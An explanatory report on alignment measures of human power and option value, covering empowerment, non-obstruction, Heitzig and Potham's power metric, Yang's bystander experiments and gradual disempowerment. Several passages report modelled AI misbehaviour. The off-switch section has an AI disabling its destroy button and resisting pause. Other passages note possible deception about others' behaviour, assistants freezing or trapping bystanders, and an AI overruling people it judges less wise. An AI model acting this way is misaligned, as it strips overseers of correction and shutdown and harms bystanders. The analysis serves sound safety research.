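Computing empowerment exactly is impractical in large environments. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes two substitutes that other researchers have used to train assistants. In 2020, Du and colleagues used the variance of the final states a person would reach by acting at random. Opening doors would increase this variance, but so would making the floor slippery, which would give the person less control. In 2024, Myers and colleagues used contrastive learning, in which a neural network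 learns compact descriptions of states by distinguishing related examples from unrelated ones.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that in some cases Du's approach worked better than trying to infer what the person wanted and helping with that. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study that estimates empowerment for language-model agents, but the study measures the agents' power, not that of the people they assist.

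### Leaving every goal attainable

Turner proposed a standard he calls non-obstruction. An AI meets it for a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set,

V(P, AI on) ≥ V(P, AI off)

Each side is the value a person would achieve by pursuing P with the skills they actually have. In Turner's example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between doughnuts and dogs. If the AI always delivers pancakes when turned on, it obstructs anyone who would rather have doughnuts or dogs.

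This is stricter than asking the AI to raise people's average ability. Suppose a person could achieve a value of 5 for each of three goals without the AI, and 12, 12 and 0 with it. The average rises from 5 to 8, but the AI obstructs the third goal.

Turner uses non-obstruction to explain why people want corrigibility, which he defines as an AI letting people correct it without manipulating them. Corrigibility alone guarantees little, since an AI that hurts one random person a day could still let people switch it off. An AI that nobody can correct might also make every goal easier to attain. But Turner still recommends building AI that people can correct, because designers can rarely be sure that an AI is non-obstructive for a wide range of goals. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a related property, shutdown instructability, and show that an AI with this property shuts down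 when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user.

Turner offers non-obstruction as a way of thinking about AI, not as a rule for choosing actions, because nobody can work out what a person would do for every possible goal. The standard can also be too lenient, because it compares the AI's effects with what would happen if it were off. If another AI were about to kill everyone anyway, this one could do so first and still count as non-obstructive.

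In other cases the standard is too strict. A commenter on the proposal imagined a person who can't yet tell two aims apart and whose current plan serves one very well and the other badly. An AI could suggest a compromise that serves the first aim 99 percent as well and the second much better. A strictly non-obstructive AI couldn't suggest it, because the person would do slightly worse on the first aim. Turner allows for small losses, but a designer then has to decide how small they must be.

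### Power in bits

In 2026, Heitzig and Potham turned the ability to attain many possible goals into an objective that an AI could plan with. They begin with one person and one goal g, which can be any set of states, such as all those in which the person is in the kitchen. The person's goal-attainment capability is

C(s, g) = 1 if state s already meets the goal, and otherwise γ · E[ C(s′, g) ]

E averages over the next state s′, given how the person acts when pursuing goal g, how other people act and what the AI will do. If the process ends before the person attains the goal, C is 0. C is therefore the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay.

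A person's individual power adds up these capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ over g of C(s, g)²

Someone who can choose any one of k goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ k bits of power, which is 1 bit for two goals and 3 bits for eight. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, each deciding between a different pair of goals, can attain each of the four goals with probability 1/2. The squared probabilities sum to 4 × 1/4 = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

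In the flat, ignoring discounting, the person has 2 bits if the door is open or if the AI always opens it on request. If the AI never opens it, the person has 0 bits. If the AI has a 50 percent chance of refusing for good, the sum is 1 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.75, which gives 0.81 bits.

Even if the AI reliably opens the door when asked, the person still depends on it. To discourage such dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI plan as if it might break down at any step. If the AI has a 10 percent chance of being out of order when the person asks to leave, the locked door gives 1.78 bits, while the open door still gives 2.

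Heitzig and Potham derive much of this formula from conditions they consider reasonable. For example, adding an unattainable goal should not change a person's power, and the bits from two unrelated situations should add up. Their conditions, together with a preference for reliability, lead to a logarithm and an exponent above 1. They choose an exponent of 2 partly for symmetry, since it gives a person log₂ k bits for full control over which of k goals comes about and −log₂ k bits if chance alone decides. They choose the formula for C because it is the simplest that meets their conditions.

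### Adding up several people's power

A simple sum of bits would let the AI take options from a weak person and give them to a strong one. Heitzig and Potham instead combine the power of everyone present as

P(s) = −log₂ Σ over people of 2^(−ξ · I)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the measure favours people with little power. At ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits contributes 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit contributes 1/2, and a person with 4 bits contributes 1/16. The AI tries to keep the sum small, so it gains most by helping the least powerful. If it has 4 bits to divide between two people, giving each 2 bits makes P equal to 1, while giving all 4 to one of them makes P about −0.09.

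With two people and ξ = 1, the measure fully protects a person's last choice. If each has 1 bit, the sum is 1. Taking that bit from one person raises their own contribution to 1, so no gain for the other can bring the sum back down to 1. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that gains to k others who each start with 1 bit can't compensate for such a loss if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

At ξ = 1, the guarantee no longer holds once there are two other people. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, for a sum of 1.5. If one loses that bit and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1.25, so the AI would accept the exchange. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

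Heitzig and Potham combine power over time and across uncertain outcomes in a similar way, and add parameters that favour steady and predictable power. The AI is more likely to choose actions that lead to higher long-term human power, but it does not always choose the highest-scoring one. They design it this way because their measure will almost certainly miss something important about power, and an AI that fully maximised the measure might sacrifice whatever it missed.

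The AI never tries to work out what anyone wants, unlike the AI in the assistance game model, which starts out uncertain about a person's goals and learns them through interaction.

### Menus, confirmations and off-switches

Heitzig and Potham work out how such an AI would behave in several small cases. In one, it decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes chooses badly. Suppose a diner is 20 times as likely to pick the dish they want as any other particular dish. A menu of 5 dishes gives the diner 1.8 bits of power, and a menu of 19 gives 2.4. A menu of 100 gives only 1.5, because the diner usually ends up with the wrong dish. An AI that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many dishes as possible.

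The AI also asks for confirmation before an irreversible action. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B but says the wrong one 10 percent of the time. The AI commits to acting only after it has heard the same order k times in a row, and starts again if the answers differ. Each answer takes one step, and the person's discount factor is 0.99. The person's capability is

γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

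where ε is the error rate. Acting on the first order gives 0.891. Requiring it twice gives 0.964, because the AI then does the wrong thing only about 1 percent of the time. Requiring it three times gives 0.958, as the extra delay costs more than the mistakes it prevents. The best choice is therefore k = 2, an order and one confirmation. The 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham describes the AI in this case as asking back twice, but the later formula gives one question.

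The planner in the valley also weighed the losses from delay against the chance to avoid an irreversible mistake. Here the new information comes from the person, and the AI waits for it because mistakes reduce the person's power. The calculation assumes the AI gives no weight to the person's power at later stages.

Another result is that the AI generally binds itself in advance when it can, for example by labelling a button with what it will do when someone presses it. It does this because people can attain more goals if they know how it will respond.

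The off-switch is a harder case because it is one of the options the AI is supposed to protect. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a working pause button and a working button that destroys the AI each give a person 1 extra bit of power. But destroying the AI removes its help permanently, while pausing it does so only temporarily, so for most parameter values the AI disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working.

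In the paper's numerical example, the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits. The AI disables its destroy button if there is more than a negligible chance that the person would press it. It leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it at fewer than about one in eleven opportunities, because having the button is worth roughly 1 bit and pressing it loses roughly 10.

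The more useful the AI believes it is, the less willing it is to be paused. If it believed its help was worth 20 bits, the threshold would fall to about one in twenty, even if its help were really worth only 2 bits. If designers want people to be able to switch the AI off regardless of how useful it believes it is, they would have to add that as a separate requirement.

Heitzig and Potham also expect, but have not proved, that the AI might gain more power than the people it serves. If it shares its research, people may not understand some of the findings, so only the AI can use them. The objective counts only human power and gives the AI no reason to avoid this. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people become more powerful too. Turner would be more concerned, since he wants to limit an AI's own power in case its goal is wrong. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that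 the AI might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment covers only a small part of this. A person in a gridworld stood behind a locked door, and the AI learned by trial and error to increase the person's power to reach any open square. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. There was only one person, so the experiment did not test how the AI would weigh people against each other.

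### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves someone else. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal square, earned a point for reaching it and then got a new goal. One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps. The other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither received any reward for the bystander's empowerment.

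An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment over the episode than it had with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened across 100 generated layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
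| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant differ significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant had less reason to intervene because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

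When the assistants couldn't freeze anyone, they got in the way more indirectly. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander boxed into a corner because the user never needed to go there.

Whether the corner case counts as harm depends on the baseline. Leaving the box in place counts as a loss compared with moving boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander, but not compared with doing nothing. The percentages also depend on the layouts, because the researchers' program looked for starting positions where boxes could trap the user and placed boxes there. The results show that helping one person can easily disempower another in tight spaces, but they don't measure how often this would happen in an office or a hospital.

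Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used a separate set of 110 layouts, in which a player had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the user earned less reward and the bystander earned more.

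A plain sum can still favour the stronger person. If the user has 3 bits and the bystander has 1, the assistant would accept a change to 5 bits and 0, because the total rises from 4 to 5. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure with ξ = 1, the assistant would reject this change, because P falls from 0.68 to −0.04. Their formula would therefore be natural to try in these layouts.

### What the AI has to know about people

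Measures of human options depend on predicting how people would use them, which a designer using relative reachability doesn't have to do. Wrong predictions can make people's options look less valuable than they are. Suppose the AI wrongly believes that the person in the study would manage to leave only one time in ten when they wanted to go to another room. Their power with the door open would then appear to be log₂(1 + 3 × 0.01), or 0.04 bits, instead of 2, so locking the door would appear to reduce it by almost nothing. The measure gives the least protection to people whose abilities the AI underestimates.

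Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of human behaviour. Empowerment doesn't need a list of goals, but it still requires knowing what actions a person can take and what those actions lead to. Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant would know this about every bystander.

A list of goals brings back the problem of the 99 paint colours. If each of the 99 lodge colours is a separate goal and the wild valley is another, a person who can choose any of them has log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Losing the wild valley forever reduces this by only 0.01 bits.

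Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others. They hope to draw a realistic set of goals from what language models have learned about people in general. They also suggest that the AI could gradually learn which goals are likely and give those more weight. That would help correct for the extra variations, but the AI would again have to guess what people want, which the approach was meant to avoid.

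Finally, someone has to decide how to weigh people against each other. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use caring coefficients, Yang and colleagues use equal weights, and Heitzig and Potham use ξ. Non-obstruction needs no such weights when only one person is involved. With several people, a rule that nobody may lose anything would stop the scheduling assistant from booking the last free meeting room for anyone.

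Heitzig and Potham also describe a less demanding use of their measure, in which an assistant could serve its own user as long as it did not expect the long-term power of everyone affected to fall below its present level. It could then book a room if the others had enough alternatives. How many are enough would depend on ξ, which the designer still has to choose.

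## Do these measures extend to the options of a whole society?

These measures extend only partly to the options of a whole society. Quasi-option value works for a society when one planner decides for it, as economists usually assumed in studies of dams and forests. It can mislead when the person deciding bears only some of the costs. The AI measures compare the results of one agent's actions with what would have happened otherwise, so they can miss a loss of options that many agents cause together.

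### A valley with a private owner

Suppose the valley now belongs to a developer who is certain to earn 1 by building. Building may also silt up a stream that a village depends on. The villagers are equally likely to lose 3 or nothing, and a survey will show which before the second period. The discount factor is 0.9.

A public planner counts the villagers' loss, so building now is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to the planner. Waiting for the survey is worth 0.9 × ½ × 1 = 0.45, because the planner will build only if the stream is safe. Without the survey the planner would never build, so quasi-option value is 0.45. The developer gets 1 by building now and 0.9 by building later, whatever the survey finds, so the developer builds at once and the survey is worth nothing to them.

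In *Options, quasi options, and the opportunity to develop a resource*, Zeitouni and Freeman (1998) let the decision-maker choose how much to build as well as when. The private return is certain, while the environmental cost drifts unpredictably and grows faster the larger the project is. Each unit of development adds an expected environmental cost of α / (r(r − α)), where r is the discount rate and α is the rate at which the cost grows. The planner stops building when another unit would earn less than this cost, whereas the private developer continues until another unit would earn nothing.

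With r at 10 percent and α at 2 percent, each unit adds a cost of 2.5. If the return on an extra unit starts at 10 and falls steadily by 1 per unit, the developer builds 10 units and the planner builds 7.5.

Often a planner controls only when a project starts, for example by withholding a permit. Zeitouni and Freeman find that if the project is too large, the planner should wait for a lower environmental cost than a project of the right size would require. They also claim that the degree of uncertainty doesn't affect when to start, which conflicts with most models of investment under uncertainty. Their result about size doesn't depend on that claim.

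An AI that acts for one person or company is in the developer's position. Even if it predicts perfectly what it will learn and when, it may give no weight to news about the villagers, because their losses are not in its reward. If the developer had to compensate the villagers in full, its figures would match the planner's and it would wait. But someone would first have to identify the villagers and value their loss.

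Public ownership doesn't guarantee patience either. Livermore (2013), in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, argues that officials often treat offshore oil drilling as a now-or-never choice and so don't properly account for the option to wait.

Rivals can also destroy the value of waiting. Kijima and Shibata describe research on pairs of firms with related options, where each firm is reluctant to wait because the other might invest first. If the winner takes everything, a firm invests as soon as the project is barely profitable.

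Suppose two firms could each build in the original valley, where building costs 1 and returns 4 or 0. Only one can have the site, and a coin toss decides which if both try at once. If both wait for the news, they share an expected 1.35, or 0.675 each. If only one waits, the firm that builds now expects 1 and the other gets nothing. If both try to build now, each expects 0.5. Each firm therefore does better by building now whatever the other does, although both would do better if both waited.

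Fujii and Ishikawa (2012), in *Quasi-option value under strategic interactions*, show that the concept of quasi-option value becomes problematic with two players. A lone planner can always ignore new information, but a player can't make a rival ignore it. Fujii and Ishikawa also find that if the players have different information, separate decisions don't produce the best outcome, and a regulator may be unable to use the option to delay.

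### Options that people hold together

Some options exist only for a group. Suppose a million residents vote on whether to dam a valley, and 60 percent are against it, so no single resident could change the result. An AI that runs the administration then abolishes the vote and leaves the valley wild. This doesn't change what any resident can bring about alone. Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power takes other people's behaviour as given, so it shows no loss for any resident, and neither does the total across residents. But together the residents have lost the ability to choose the dam if they change their minds.

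Adding up individual options can also give too high a total. Ten employees may each be able to book the last free meeting room, but only one of them can have it.

A designer could measure the options of groups by treating each group as a single actor, but thirty people form more than a billion possible groups, and most of those can't act as one. To act together, a group needs an institution that turns separate actions into a joint decision, such as a ballot, a trade union or a court. A measure of society's options would therefore have to include the condition of its institutions, which may deteriorate while every individual's list of permitted actions stays the same.

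### Losing control one reasonable step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose such options without any AI system seizing power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these systems have always needed human work and thought. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

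If AI can do the work more cheaply than people, firms that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. As workers earn less, their spending has less influence on what firms produce. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising, and a state that replaces them with machines removes that check too.

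Fixing one of these systems can weaken another. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes for revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", although no single step toward it has to be. A company that replaces its junior accountants with software can hire accountants again next year. But students who expect the software to improve stop training as accountants, and after a generation there may be few left to hire. The loss of influence can continue even while each AI system does exactly what its owner specified.

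The scenario is a forecast that depends on AI replacing people in nearly all kinds of work, not just changing which work they do. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such accounts and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stalled while firms still needed many workers, those workers would keep some of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to check whether the drift is happening, such as tracking AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, and tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

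### Ten systems and one option

A penalty on each AI system might not prevent this, even though small losses would seem to incur some penalty. The following argument is original to this report.

Suppose ten firms each have an AI system that is about to build in the valley, and construction by any one of them ends the wild valley for good. Each system has an impact penalty with an inaction baseline. If one system did nothing, the other nine would still build, so the wild valley is already lost in its baseline. Each system's penalty for losing the valley is therefore zero, whatever the weight λ. A single system acting alone would have had the full relative reachability penalty of 0.50.

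The stepwise baseline gives the same result if all ten systems act at once, or if its inaction rollout predicts that the others will build. A system that wrongly assumed it was alone would receive the full penalty, so better forecasts of the other systems would weaken the protection.

The penalties can also leave out much of the loss when each system damages something different. Suppose ten systems each break one of ten vases and nothing else varies, which gives 1,024 possible states. If one system leaves its vase intact, the other nine still break, and two states remain reachable instead of one, so undiscounted relative reachability penalises each system by only 1/1,024. The ten penalties add up to about 1 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for a single system that breaks all the vases. Attainable utility preservation with a separate goal for each vase would avoid this, because each system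 would be penalised for breaking its own vase. It wouldn't help with the valley, where all ten systems destroy the same thing.

Similarly, a company's AI can replace its trainee accountants and correctly predict that the profession would shrink just as much if it didn't, because thousands of other companies are replacing theirs.

A joint baseline would compare the outcome with a world in which none of the systems had acted. The valley is intact in that world, so the comparison shows the loss. To use this baseline, someone has to decide which systems belong in the group and find out what each of them plans to do, even though they belong to competing firms. The more systems the baseline assumes to be inactive, the harder that world is to predict. And if hospitals, banks and power grids already rely on AI, a world where every system suddenly does nothing would be a disaster, and almost any behaviour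 would look good by comparison.

Someone also has to decide how to divide the loss among the systems. Suppose society loses 5 if an option is closed, and each of the ten systems would gain 0.4 by helping to close it. The total gain is 4, so they should all refrain. With individual baselines, none of them is penalized and all take part. Penalizing each by a tenth of the loss, or 0.5, would stop them. Penalizing each by the full 5 would too, but it would still stop them if each gained 2, when the total gain of 20 would far exceed the loss.

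Even a perfect division of the loss fails if one firm switches off the penalty and builds anyway. A limit on the total, like a catch quota in a fishery, may be easier to enforce than a penalty inside every system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event. It concludes that much of the work on this risk would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

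### Effects that nobody has listed

All the measures so far require a list, whether of outcomes with their probabilities, of states or of goals.

Random goals give some protection to purposes that the designer didn't think of, but not to features missing from the agent's description of the world. If the model of the valley has no variable for the fish, no goal can depend on them, however many goals the designer draws.

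Zeitouni and Freeman instead model discoveries of unknown benefits only as random changes in one total cost. For example, a tract of land may contain plants with undiscovered medical uses, or it may refill an unmapped aquifer. The planner has to know how much the total cost tends to change, but not what will change it. Past surprises may provide a reasonable estimate for a familiar kind of project, but there may be no comparable record for a new technology.

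A rough estimate can justify a general premium on reversibility. Suppose a project is worth 1 on average, but has a one in ten chance of a surprise that is equally likely to add 5 or subtract 5. If people can't undo the project, the average is still 1. If they can undo it without loss, they do so after the bad surprise and end up with 0 instead of −4, which raises the average to 1.2. The reversible version is therefore worth 0.2 more, and people can estimate this without knowing what the surprise will be.

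This premium is a reason to prefer a reversible version of a project if one exists. If none exists, the premium doesn't justify rejecting the project, because the irreversible project is still worth 1. Delaying it helps only if the surprise would be discovered even without starting the project. A penalty on everything irreversible would block good projects, and it could not settle cases like climate policy, where delay is also irreversible.

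Laws and institutions can often be made reversible by making them temporary. In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a set amount of computation, unless people renew them. He cites the success of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill also notes that governments and companies might spend enormous resources competing for influence whenever an agreement comes up for renewal.

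### Should humanity keep its options open?

The broadest version of the argument applies to all of humanity. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. That requires avoiding existential catastrophes, which he defines to include human extinction and any permanent, drastic failure to achieve a good future. Some people who work on AI alignment would similarly be content with AI that gives people the time and safety to work out what they want, and lets them decide when AI should take part.

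MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome. In this state, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. To keep viatopia within reach, he recommends preventing dictatorships that use advanced AI to entrench themselves, delaying large claims on resources in space, and slowing any period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development.

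A country that slows down faces the same problem as the two firms in the valley, because it may lose its lead to one that doesn't. MacAskill is somewhat optimistic, since few leaders want an economy that doubles every six months, and countries that can detect cheating have many chances to respond to it. One of his proposals is to give a single country or coalition a lead large enough that it could pause without losing it. He warns that this could also produce a dictatorship, which would close most of the options the pause was meant to keep open.

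A section of a philosophy master's thesis, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, disputes that uncertainty gives preventing extinction much option value. An option is valuable only if whoever holds it later can use new information to choose well. Future people would need both the ability to change course and the motivation to do so for everyone's good. Preventing extinction would probably give them great power without making them wise. And if they are wise, powerful and well coordinated, their future will probably be good anyway, so they will rarely need the option to end it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same point about the worst futures, whose inhabitants are unlikely to have the control or the concern for others that ending such a future would require.

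Suppose there is an even chance that future people will be wise and capable. Their future turns out badly 2 percent of the time if they are, and 40 percent of the time if they are not. The overall chance of a bad future is then 21 percent, but people could use the option in only 1 of those 21 percentage points. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept that the option value is small because indifferent or malicious people would make worse decisions than we could today. They support preventing extinction on other grounds.

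The objection is strongest against the idea that survival is valuable because people could later choose extinction. It is weaker against Bostrom's wider claim, which includes improving people's judgement, and against viatopia, which requires careful decisions by definition. Both accept that keeping an option open is not enough. But they then depend on a plan for making future decision-makers wiser, and that plan's chance of success limits how valuable the option can be.

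The same condition applies to the economists' formula, which assumes that the later choice is the best one by the planner's own standards. In the original valley, waiting is worth 1.35 at β = 0.9 if the planner's successor uses the news well. If the successor might ignore the news and build regardless, waiting is better than building now only if the chance that the successor uses the news well is above 22 percent. If a bad successor would build only when the returns are 0, that chance must be above about 81 percent.

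An AI could use this reasoning against the people it serves. If it rated their judgement at 70 percent and its own at 95 percent, it would conclude that their options were worth little and that it should decide for them. That conclusion depends on the AI's estimate of its own judgement. People can correct that estimate only if they still have the option to overrule the AI.
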